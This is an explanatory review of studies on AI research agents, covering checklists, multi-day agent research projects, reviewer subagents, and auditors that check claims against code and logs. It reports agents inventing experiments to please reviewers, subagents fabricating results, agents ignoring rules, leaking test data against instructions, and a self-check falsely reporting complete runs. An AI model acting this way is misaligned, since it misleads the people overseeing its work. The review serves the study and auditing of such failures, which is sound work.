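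*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) tested a checklist on agents that review other people's experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed 72 projects by graduate students who had fitted models to data such as disease counts. One version of the agent had skill files with a 13-item checklist and notes on common errors from the course. In one semester's 16 projects, this version reported a missing comparison with a simple statistical model as a major problem about 13 times, while the version without skill files never did. Sonnet 4.6's training surely covered such comparisons, so the checklist seems to have prompted the agent to check for something it would otherwise have missed.

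The checklist did not improve the reviews overall on the study's main measure. With it, the agent found 36.3% of the problems human reviewers had raised, compared with 32.3% without skill files, but the differences among the four versions tested were not significant. Without skill files, the agent focused more on bugs, such as a disease model that counted recoveries instead of new infections. Each review could list at most 15 points, so items from the checklist may have crowded out other findings. An agent planning its own experiment has no such limit, but each extra baseline uses some of its limited time.

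A checklist is well suited to catching missing baselines because the agent only has to notice that something is absent. Leakage is harder to catch because the agent must inspect the data and understand how information could pass from one part to another.

*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a planned benchmark that will run research tasks without skills, with skills chosen by a person, and with a library from which the agent must choose. Some of its automatic checks will measure overclaiming directly, by testing whether the report claims only what the evidence supports and whether the agent declines to draw a conclusion when the evidence is too weak. The November version has no results and only four tasks, all in materials science and biology.

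### Checklists for readers of agent papers

Other checklists are meant to help people judge a paper after the agent has finished. Ding and colleagues' checklist calls for material that a reviewer can inspect and sets the minimum evidence for each item. Their survey shows the need for these requirements, since published seeds and traces were scarce and only nine of the 24 runnable systems reported any method for checking that their ideas were new.

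Ding and colleagues also recorded whether each paper disclosed how it had selected its results. The two coders agreed less often on this than on which files were available. Papers may describe their selection too vaguely for two careful readers to agree.

Studies of skills need similar disclosure, since the scaffold determines how an agent finds and loads a skill. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) examined 325 experiments with coding agents in peer-reviewed papers. The papers gave the exact version of every scaffold for only 15 of these experiments. They gave the version of every model for 238, but included a date in every version for only 30 of those. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, offers a reporting checklist for papers that claim a skill or tool improves an agent. Researchers could complete most of it from runs they already do. For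 example, the checklist would show when a study had run each task only once per condition, which matters because a change from fail to pass might not happen again.

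## Two six-day projects with written rules and AI reviewers

An agent that works for several days has many chances to forget a rule, reinterpret it or decide that it has done enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two six-day projects in which the agents had written rules, a minimum exploration period and several AI reviewers.

The researchers call their method a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good but unpublished paper, works on it without seeing the paper, and writes its own. The paper's original authors then grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the same question. Nobody ran the projects without the rules, so the study shows whether the agents followed each rule, but not how much the rules helped.

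### The two questions

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The question in the Personas project was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that researchers can measure and adjust separately by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

The TabPFN project was about models that make predictions on tabular data from labelled examples in their input, without further training. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when new data have changed in a way that makes the predictions worse, but ignores harmless changes. The detector had to work without the correct answers for the new data and exploit something specific to this type of model.

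Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both projects in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each run had $3,000 for model use, separate credit for GPUs, internet access, and subagents, which are other model instances that the main agent can give tasks to. The researchers extended the original five-day deadline by a day after the agents submitted drafts that scored below acceptance in their own reviews. They also patched a fault in OpenClaw and asked for more readable rewrites, but left the research to the agents.

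### The grades and the design errors

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the Personas paper 2 out of 6, a reject. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1, a strong reject.

The Personas agent studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) that appeared to be hand-picked, and its results did not extend to a larger set of ten. It measured each trait mainly by the share of words that came from a list for that trait. But it had trained the model on text typical of the trait, so the score could rise even if the model had learned only the vocabulary. The training datasets were small, and the agent had written them itself or generated them with a model. Africa also lacked a control model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, which would have shown how much any fine-tuning changes the weights.

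The small datasets also weaken the result that interested Africa most. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. The agent found that a model could pick up the style of such answers without the misbehaviour. But the agent never produced harmful behaviour at all, and Africa suspected this was largely because of the datasets, since the effect is hard to elicit. The finding may therefore be the result of a weak test.

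In the TabPFN project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on synthetic data. It then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Even if the six tests had been reliable, they would be weak evidence about the ideas the agent never tried. If 39% of comparable ideas worked, all six independent attempts would still fail one time in twenty.

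The agent also proposed a simpler detector that used only the model's predictions. It beat two published methods, Detectron and D3M, on datasets the agent had artificially altered. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a harmful change above a harmless one, was 0.76 on these datasets but 0.60 on real changes. Guessing would give 0.5. The agent did not compare the detector with the published methods on the real changes. It had also written its own version of D3M, although the original code is public, so a fault in that version could explain some of the apparent advantage. Nguyen thought the new detector was either an existing method or part of one.

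### What became of the written rules

In pilot runs, the agents settled on an approach too early, so Kirgis and colleagues did not let the agent start writing the paper in the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough.

The Personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours and try three methods. After a quick test of the first method gave some positive results, it dropped the other two and ended its exploration after five hours. The TabPFN agent explored into the second day but committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned.

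The gate had two weaknesses. A subagent could open it early, and it blocked writing, but the harmful step was choosing a method. An agent can make that choice in the first hour and spend the other 47 hours collecting support for it. A better gate might require the agent to get a result for each planned method on at least one real dataset before dropping any.

The agents also broke simpler rules. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for exceeding its nine-page limit. Both abstracts were also too long. Each agent had a $60 credit for refine.ink, the strongest AI reviewing tool available to it, but only one used it. Both were encouraged to spend their remaining budgets and could check them at any time, yet the Personas agent used just over a third of its model budget and the TabPFN agent about 40%.

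The agents acknowledged the rules early on and ignored them later, which Kirgis and colleagues call instruction drift. A likely cause is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older parts of a long session with a summary to free up space in the context window. A rule that the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model. The OpenClaw fault may have made this worse, because the researchers' patch reset the session each time the fault occurred, 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. The researchers doubt that the resets mattered much, since both papers were poor and failed in similar ways, but two runs on different questions aren't enough to settle this.

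Besides forgetting, another possible explanation is that the rules were not enforced. Nothing stopped an agent from submitting a ten-page paper, though a program could easily have checked the page count, the length of the abstract, and whether the agent had used its review credit. Checking whether the agent had explored enough would have been harder.

After the pilot runs, the researchers also tried having Claude Fable 5 improve the scaffold. They gave it the results, the full logs and the OpenClaw documentation, and told it to prevent the same failures. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single cases and swapped rules and heuristics throughout. These edits did not seem to solve the underlying problems, although the researchers did not measure their effect separately. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have contributed. More reasoning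 per step did help, since the pilots, which ran without it, produced shallower literature reviews and much worse writing.

### How the agents responded to reviewers

Each main agent could send its paper to a reviewer subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The main agent also had instructions to use three outside tools: refine.ink, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer and the CMU Paper Reviewer.

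The subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Its final reviews included many of the graders' main objections, as the table shows.

| Human grader | Reviewer subagent |
|---|---|
| The five traits look hand-picked | The traits are "the friendliest possible case" |
| The word-list measure may be circular | Asks how a fixed word list can tell verbosity from topic |
| A few failed signals can't show that none will work | Six failed statistics do "not establish no advantage" |
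| The paper makes no original positive contribution | It "largely confirms an existing prior" |
| The text is heavily hedged and hard to follow | One long hedged passage "argues with hypothetical reviewers" |

The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Africa wrote in a progress report that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The caveats also made the paper harder to read, so it received the lowest possible grade for clarity.

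This is more than many agents did in the 800 AutoResearchEval runs, where they noted serious flaws but didn't change their conclusions. But rewording can't fix a circular measure or a hand-picked dataset. The narrowing was also inconsistent, since the TabPFN paper still presented its sweeping negative claim as a main contribution.

The agents sometimes ran new experiments in response to criticism. After its first review gave the paper 3 out of 10, the Personas agent ran stronger follow-up tests that the reviewer had demanded. It later compared its method with a rival on an identical training budget. The result overturned the paper's headline claim, and the agent reported this. During the extra day, it spent nine hours testing a new method on three graphics processors and recorded that the method had failed. These were good decisions, but the project was still weak. Neither agent started again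 with better data or a different approach, although both had the money to do so.

The reviews may be partly to blame. They listed fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The subagent was also milder than the graders, and its most common verdict was "weak reject". It reviewed only bad papers, so its rejections don't show that it can recognise good ones. The outside tools also disagreed. The Stanford tool recommended acceptance for early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The other reviewers were much more negative, so relying on the most favourable review was a form of post-hoc selection.

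The task may have made things worse, because it required a paper and had no option for reporting that nothing was worth publishing. An agent whose ideas had all failed could still complete the task by writing up the failures.

### Misreported results

The written instruction that the main agent double-check its subagents seems to have worked. The researchers found five cases in which a subagent had made up or misrepresented a result. The main agent caught all five, and none reached the final papers. The researchers also read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed, and found no experiment or result that an agent had hidden or misrepresented to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents started with more marketable claims and gave them up when the evidence went against them. When a test on a second tabular model seemed to reverse the TabPFN paper's negative finding,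 the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

Five catches out of five is encouraging, but the true rate could be as low as about 55%. The researchers could also count only the cases that somebody noticed. As in the leak experiments, a definite instruction may have worked better than a vague one, because an agent can check a subagent's number against a log file but has to decide for itself how much exploration is enough.

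The finding also covers only deliberate misrepresentation. Africa wrote that the Personas results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", and a paper can report such choices openly and still be misleading. Some of the researchers' collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, because it is an easy way to finish. Nguyen noticed that the main text and appendix of the TabPFN paper described its detector in incompatible ways.

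### When a reviewer asks for an experiment that does not exist

Reviewer feedback had a much worse effect in an earlier system. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI-scientist system from the University of Tokyo that starts from a published paper and its code. Claude Sonnet 4, running in Claude Code, revises the published method up to 50 times until it beats the original score, then runs ablations. A writing agent drafts the paper and revises it in response to AI reviewers running GPT-4o.

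When a reviewer said the ablation studies were insufficient, the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. The reviewer saw only the text, so it couldn't distinguish invented experiments from real ones.

Miyai and colleagues tried two ways to stop the writing agent from inventing data and results. They first told it in capital letters not to do so if the feedback asked for a new experiment, but it still tended to. They then gave it structured summaries of the real experiments with detailed descriptions of each setting, which they considered particularly important. They do not report how often the agent invented results under either condition, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

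The two remedies together did not solve the problem. Miyai and colleagues generated 18 papers, selected the best one for each of three source papers, and checked these three against the code and results. They cite two that described experiments nobody had run. The invented experiments were in the ablations and supplementary analyses, where readers are less likely to notice them than in the main results. For one source paper, two drafts had higher review scores than the selected one but contained more invented numbers and claims.

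The OpenClaw agents also received critical reviews from a model that could see only the PDF, but they did not make up experiments in response, possibly because they could run the experiments a reviewer asked for and had plenty of money left. The Tokyo system handled reviews in its writing phase, after the experiments had ended, so the writing agent could only decline the request, add a caveat or invent a result. The OpenClaw runs also used a model that was about a year newer, and their main agent was told to double-check. We can't tell from the two studies which of these differences mattered. Still, a writing agent that receives reviews should have a way to request a real experiment.

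The Tokyo system also made design errors during its experiments. One source paper was about detecting images that belong to none of the known categories. The standard test code processes familiar and unfamiliar images in separate batches. The coding agent often wrote methods that adjusted each score using statistics from the whole batch. Those statistics depended on whether the batch was familiar or unfamiliar, so they leaked the answer into the method and the gains were false. Miyai and colleagues say an expert would notice this immediately. None of the three selected papers used a method with leaked test data.

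### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

A better scaffold might have prevented some of the failures in the six-day projects. Cong Lu, a co-creator of The AI Scientist, told *Nature* that the agents had too few guardrails and that a more restrictive scaffold would easily fix some of the problems, according to Huxiu's Chinese republication, *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators whether a stronger scaffold could prevent a failure to make even moderate progress. Three answered yes, eight maybe and one no.

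The researchers therefore repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The rules were in a single file that the agent read on every turn, so compaction could not remove them for long. If the agent stopped while it still had time and money, another instance of GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the paper, and the software restarted the agent with that review.

This fixed the underspending, but the agent then used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses before it started testing its chosen method on a larger scale, and had a few hundred dollars left for writing. The experiments were again too small, and the paper made no new contribution, had badly formatted figures and lacked appendices. This assessment comes from the researchers, because the published grades cover only the two Opus papers.

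In the repeat, GPT-5.6 Sol also did some things well. It registered its hypotheses, reported a negative result honestly and found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the Opus agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. The similar failures suggest that OpenClaw and forgotten rules don't fully explain what went wrong. However, the researchers spent less time developing the Codex setup, so Lu's objection still applies. Nobody has tested these projects in a scaffold that enforces fair baselines, minimum sample sizes or a return to exploration after repeated rejections.

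### Graders, biases and five runs

The study's five runs were two pilots, the two graded projects and the repeat. The graders were coauthors of the evaluation and knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions themselves, in their own way. In a side comment, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which is unfair because the agent never saw that paper.

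This bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. Most of the objections concern things outsiders can check, such as the choice of traits or the missing comparisons on real data, and the reviewer subagent, which had no rival paper to defend, raised many of them too. A blind reviewer might have given a point or two more, but the TabPFN paper would have needed three more points even for a borderline acceptance.

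In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), their essay on the study, lead researchers Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Their team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs, and people who expect agents to lack creativity may find more examples of this in them. Some coauthors interpret the same behaviour as poor reasoning or as an inability to abandon an early conclusion. The team released the reviews, the survey answers, and the logs for the project whose original paper is now public. They want future studies to include researchers who disagree with them.

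In the survey, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nine of 11 expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix, but this did not happen. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem except the fault in OpenClaw.

### Newer models under stated rules

The team planned follow-ups on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but does not appear to have published any. The closest later test, by a different group, is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026). It had nine agents each write 15 follow-up papers on problems proposed by scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories. Most of the problems are in physics, chemistry, materials science and quantum computing. The agents had no time limit, and the software restarted them up to five times if their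 work was incomplete.

The task description set rules of conduct, for example that every number in the paper must be traceable to a log entry. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, code and logs against these rules and found that 114 of the 135 papers broke at least one. It found 90 papers that did not match the code or the planned procedure, 85 with numbers that contradicted the records, 68 that reported work the agent had not done, and 23 for which the agent had used held-out data during development.

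The results differed greatly between models working under the same rules. GPT-6 Astra followed all of them in 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol in six and Claude Opus 5.5 in four. None of the papers by the other six agents, including Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, passed even 90% of the checks. GPT-6 Astra may have judged its own papers leniently, but this can't explain the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5. No agents worked without the rules, so the newer models may make fewer such errors even without them.

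In Lee and colleagues' study, 12 of Opus 4.8's 15 papers contained numbers that contradicted the records, whereas the same model's two papers from the six-day projects contained no misrepresented results. At the error rate Lee and colleagues found, two papers would both be free of such errors only 4% of the time. The instruction to double-check subagents may have made the difference, but the studies also used different criteria. Lee and colleagues' judge counted any mismatch, including honest mistakes, while Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception. The judge could well have counted the two incompatible descriptions of the TabPFN detector as a mismatch.

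Lee and colleagues also inspected 64 traces by hand. In 58, the agent was too lenient when checking its own work. In 34, it recognised it had missed a requirement, then documented the shortfall or carried on without fixing it, much as the OpenClaw agents had.

One of the lenient checks was a program that Fable 5 wrote to confirm that its experiments were complete. The agent had planned to test four versions of a method at two settings, but its launch script included only one setting. The program took its list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs were missing. The agent trusted this report in its later reviews.

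## Auditor agents that compare claims with code and logs

A reader cannot tell from a paper alone whether a sentence such as "we tuned all settings on the validation set" is true. Leakage may come from the order of two lines of code, and post-hoc selection may involve runs that the agent left out of the paper. A reader can judge some design choices from the text, as the reviewer subagent in the six-day projects did, but needs the code, data and logs to find most other errors.

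### The same auditor with and without the logs

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah measured how much logs and code help an auditor detect errors. For each of the four errors they had tested for, they assembled 200 projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, half with the error and half without. An auditor running Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, classified each project as containing the error or not. It received the task description, rules for detecting the error, and either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

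The auditor was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code. In the table, false alarms are the share of sound projects that the auditor flagged.

| Error | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Errors caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
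| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

The improvement is largest for leakage, but Luo and colleagues planted those leaks. Neither system had leaked test data by itself, so the researchers changed the code to add the test set to the training data and edited the logs to match. They do not mention changing the papers. If they left the papers unchanged, the papers contained no trace of the leak, and no one reading only the papers could have detected it better than chance. A real leak would raise the reported score, which might look suspicious. Training on the whole test set is also about the crudest leak possible, so the auditor would probably catch fewer leaks that come from near-duplicates or preprocessing, though a newer model might catch more.

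The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice, because most papers do not contain any given error. In AutoResearchEval, the judge found leakage or grader-fitting in about 10% of runs. If 100 of 1,000 papers contained leakage, this auditor would flag 83 of them and 198 of the 900 sound ones, so about 70% of its flags would be wrong.

### An audit in three stages

*ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes a May 2026 research scaffold with more than 65 skill files and a three-stage audit. One model does the research and another reviews it. By default, the two come from different families, so GPT-5.4 might review a Claude model's work, for example. The research model gives the reviewer only file paths and an objective, because a reviewer that also received a summary might judge the summary instead of the work.

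Suppose an agent writes that its new classifier "improves image recognition by 3 points". In the first stage, the reviewer reads the evaluation code and the output files and looks for five faults:

- reference answers that a model produced, when they should come from the dataset;
- scores divided by a quantity taken from the model's own predictions;
- reported numbers that do not match any output file;
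- metrics that appear in the code but never run;
- claims that go beyond the datasets, seeds or settings tested.

The auditor records a warning because the agent used only one dataset. The warning does not stop the work, but it stays attached to the claim in later stages.

The second stage compares each claim with the results and marks it as supported, partially supported or invalidated. The example would probably count as partially supported, because the gain is real on one dataset. A claim that failed the first stage cannot count as fully supported until the agent fixes the problem. The verdicts and the evidence for them go into a list called the claim ledger.

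In the third stage, a reviewer reads the manuscript, the claim ledger, the raw results and the configuration files. It starts in a fresh session with no memory of the project, so it doesn't inherit the agent's explanations or its own earlier opinion. It checks the arithmetic and whether the settings in the paper match those in the files. It might also find that a reported 3-point gain comes from the best of five seeds and that the average gain is 1 point.

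The audit has some gaps. The five faults that the first stage checks for do not include overlap between training and test data or an untuned baseline, so an experiment with either could pass. According to the scaffold's list of skills, the second stage does not call the reviewer, which suggests that the working agent judges its own claims there. Users can also choose two models from the same family.

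Yang and colleagues did not measure whether the audit reduces errors. They describe one overnight run in which the system removed unsupported claims, launched more than 20 experiments and raised the score its reviewer gave the paper from 5.0 to 7.5 out of 10. The agent revised the paper to satisfy that reviewer, so the higher score is weak evidence of a better paper. Yang and colleagues added the audit because, they warn, a working agent will try to deceive the reviewer to get a better score quickly.

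Some useful checks are much simpler. *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of whether agents can reproduce published machine-learning results, instructs its auditor to search the code for the exact reported number, since a match may mean that someone typed the result in. The auditor also checks that the scoring code computes the right metric rather than an easier one, and that the results file was created during the run.

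### Why rerunning the code is not enough

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (September 2026) compared checking an experiment by rerunning it with checking it by reading the code. They started with 188 repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated system that searches for better-performing AI models. Each repository contains an agent's report, code and results. They excluded 92, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable, and audited the other 96. Three Claude models proposed possible problems, and three of the researchers checked each one by hand.

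Reading the code revealed at least one problem in 28 of the 96 repositories. The researchers counted 10 cases where the code differed substantially from the described method and seven of leakage. In four cases, the code did not use the stated hyperparameters, and in another four, part of the method was missing. One component never ran, and one result was typed directly into the code. A final group of six includes missing software dependencies and exposed passwords or keys. The other cases total 27, so at least one of the 28 repositories had problems only from this final group.

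The reported numbers could be reproduced in 33 repositories, but in eight of these the code contradicted the report. A check that only reran the code would have passed all eight. The researchers' auditor, ReAgent, caught seven of them by reading the code.

A rerun repeats any leakage in the original program. It can also reproduce a number that came from a different method than the one reported. In one repository, the agent reported reducing the error on a treatment-effect benchmark from 0.1829 to 0.1539 by giving the model an estimate of each person's chance of receiving the treatment, but the evaluation code used another technique. A rerun also cannot detect post-hoc selection. ReAgent reproduced a score that had risen from 99.31 to 99.42 after twelve rounds of optimisation, but a matching score does not show whether the 0.11-point gain reflects more than luck in picking the best attempt.

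Reading the code alone cannot confirm a reported number, because code that matches the report may never have produced that number. A failed rerun can also mislead. In one case, ReAgent got an image-quality score of 30.66 instead of 32.24 because the file that should have held the trained model was a web page. It correctly recorded the rerun as blocked and did not treat the lower score as evidence against the report.

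Shen and colleagues also compared ReAgent with OpenAI's Codex and an adapted version of Luo and colleagues' auditor. All three ran GPT-5.4. The counts below are calculated from the accuracy and recall that Shen and colleagues report for reading the code.

| Auditor | Flagged, of 28 repositories with problems | Flagged, of 68 sound repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues' auditor, adapted | 28 | 66 |
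| Codex | 19 | 47 |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 |

The adapted auditor caught every problem by flagging almost every repository. Both it and Codex were right less often than an auditor that approved all 96 repositories would have been. ReAgent was much better, but 16 of its 39 flags were wrong. Some of the false alarms may be real problems that the Claude models and the researchers missed. The comparison may also favour ReAgent, because its developers produced the answer key and the other auditors were not designed for this task.

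### A real number from the wrong run

An agent can also report a number that one of its programs produced for a different experiment. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the 135 follow-up papers discussed in the last section. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. An auditor that only searches the files for the number would accept 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

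Their own checker compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to matching values in the result files. It then repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly different numbers, which for 0.4583 range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the claim only if the labels for the original number match the surrounding words well, and better than the labels for any altered number. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched an entry labelled as the half-chain entropy, so the checker certified it. In another, a result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify it.

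Human labellers could trace 78 of the 85 claims that the checker certified. But the checker certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the others were also traceable (57% in one sample and 72% in another). Treating every uncertified number as false would therefore reject more traceable claims than untraceable ones. A language model given the same evidence confirmed more of the traceable claims than the checker did, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

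### Planted errors and better records

How records are kept also affects what an auditor finds. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, November 2026) describes a research agent that saves its full state after every query, keeps all versions of its code, and summarises its findings after each round. An auditor agent can search these records, trace a claim to the analysis behind it, and rerun that analysis.

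To test the records, the researchers took 50 claims per system from reports on classifying variable stars by DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos (another AI-scientist system) and an ordinary coding agent. They corrupted 25 of each 50, for example by inflating a score, removing a caveat or describing a validation that never took place. They repeated this with five different selections. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, then had to use each system's records to find the false claims.

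With DiscoveryAgent's records, the auditor achieved an F1 score of 0.965. F1 combines the share of false claims that the auditor caught with the share of claims it marked false that really were false, and a perfect score is 1. Scores were lower with records from Kosmos and the coding agent, and the gap was wider when two other versions of GPT-5.6 did the auditing. With only the reports, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Marking every claim false would have scored 0.67, so without records the auditor probably marked most of the false claims as supported or uncertain.

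The errors the auditor missed suggest why organised records help. One corrupted Kosmos claim gave the share of stars with data in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught it, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true value. In the coding agent's report, the researchers removed a warning that the agent had used the same validation set to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the omission. The records contained evidence of the reuse, but it was scattered across separate experiments.

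That warning concerned a design error, but the task was still to find differences between a report and its records. If an agent had leaked test data and described this accurately, its claim would have counted as true. Half the claims were false, a far higher share than an auditor would normally face. Each system's auditor also checked different claims, although DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

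In a small study, eight machine-learning researchers had an hour to find 36 errors planted in an agent's paper. The four with an auditor agent found an average of 3.5 errors each, about a tenth of the total, while the four with only the paper and code averaged 0.25. The second group could not use any AI tools, so the study shows that AI help was useful, but not that DiscoveryAgent's records were better than ordinary logs.

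Auditors also found errors that nobody had planted. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, which undermined that round's conclusion. In a project on predicting how mutations affect proteins, an auditor traced some stored predictions to test data that the agent had downloaded from the internet against its instructions. Queen and colleagues restored the project to its last state before the download, blocked known sources of the benchmark's results, tightened access to files, and reran the later rounds. Further audits found no more leakage.

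In this case, the written rule failed to prevent the leak, and the auditor discovered the download only afterwards. The audit kept the leaked data out of the final result, but only the new block, a gate, could prevent a repeat.

### From finding errors to preventing them

An auditor prevents errors in published work only if someone acts on its findings. Luo and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues audited finished projects and did not return the findings to the agents. Their results, like those of DiscoveryAgent's experiments with planted errors, show that auditors can find errors, but not that the next version of a paper would contain fewer.

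*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for prevention. It describes a system built at Google Cloud that compares every claim in a draft with its source, such as a log or the bibliography. The system then rewrites or removes unsupported claims, and accepts the paper only when no serious violations remain. The researchers had this system and four others each write 15 papers on five computer-systems problems, then applied the same audit to all 75. All five systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers left three papers per system out of the score check because those scores depend on the hardware.

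| System | Reported score reproduced | Method matches code | Invented references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 337 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 | 21 of 222 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 42 of 201 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 196 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 159 |

ScientistOne's final papers did contain fewer reporting errors, but the comparison does not show how much of this is due to the claim check, because the systems differ in many other ways and the researchers do not report results for ScientistOne without the check. The AI Scientist v2 also had no invented references, because it takes them from a database. Its methods and code matched poorly partly because it was adapted to tasks it was not designed for. ScientistOne's developers also designed the audit, which looks for much the same faults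 as their claim check.

The check also missed at least one serious case. A ScientistOne paper described a solver guided by a language model, but the submitted program was a fixed set of routing rules that never called one.

Accurate reporting does not fix a weak experiment either. An automatic reviewer gave ScientistOne's papers an average of 2.3 out of 4 for soundness, higher than the other systems' 1.1 to 1.9. Across all the systems, one of the reviewer's two most frequent complaints was a lack of comparisons with published baselines. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), an audit of one generated report found no substantive mismatch in its code names, parameters, citations or metrics, but the report's comparisons of the system's components were still incomplete.

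### False alarms, cost and shared blind spots

When an auditor's findings are returned to the agent, false alarms may lead it to weaken correct claims or use up its budget on unnecessary experiments. If the agent can resubmit its work, it may also get past the auditor by luck. If an auditor catches a leak 83% of the time and its verdicts are independent, a paper submitted four times without fixing the leak has a 53% chance of passing at least once. Real verdicts on the same paper would be correlated, which lowers that chance, but the agent could raise it by rewriting its method description each time. It is safer to keep every objection open until the agent has changed the code or the claim, even if a later audit does not repeat the objection.

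Audits that rerun experiments can cost as much as the original research, and they may be impossible, as with the 79 AutoSOTA repositories that lacked a dataset or trained model. Reading files costs less, and text searches or a checker like the one by Alfaqeeh and colleagues need no language model. Queen and colleagues call DiscoveryAgent expensive and say that cost kept them from testing its components separately.

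An auditor may also overlook the same errors as the working model. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and corrects 60 itself. An independent auditor that catches 80% of errors would find 32 of the remaining 40. An auditor running the same model might find far fewer, because those 40 are the ones the model tends to overlook. Tests with planted errors do not measure this, because the working model has not already corrected the ones it can catch.

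Yang and colleagues use a reviewer from another model family for this reason, but they did not test the reasoning. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study by Song, which found that a different model can catch errors that a same-model reviewer misses, but that the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence. A weak model from another company may therefore be a worse auditor than a second copy of a strong model.

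Auditors from different companies can also disagree about which papers should pass. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers that GPT-6 Astra had judged, using the same instructions and criteria, and Opus passed twice as many as Astra. Both ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and open-weight models) in the same order, which is some evidence that Astra did not favour OpenAI's models. The two judges ran in different software and had different access to the files, so the difference in pass rates may not come from the models alone.

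Yang and colleagues have outlined an experiment that could settle part of this question. It would give at least 12 paper drafts to a model reviewing its own work, a second agent running the same model, and a reviewer from another model family, all with the same computing budget. Human raters, without knowing which reviewer was involved, would assess the problems found, the false alarms and the quality of the revisions. The experiment could measure whether audits prevent design errors only if the agents could also rerun their experiments afterward.
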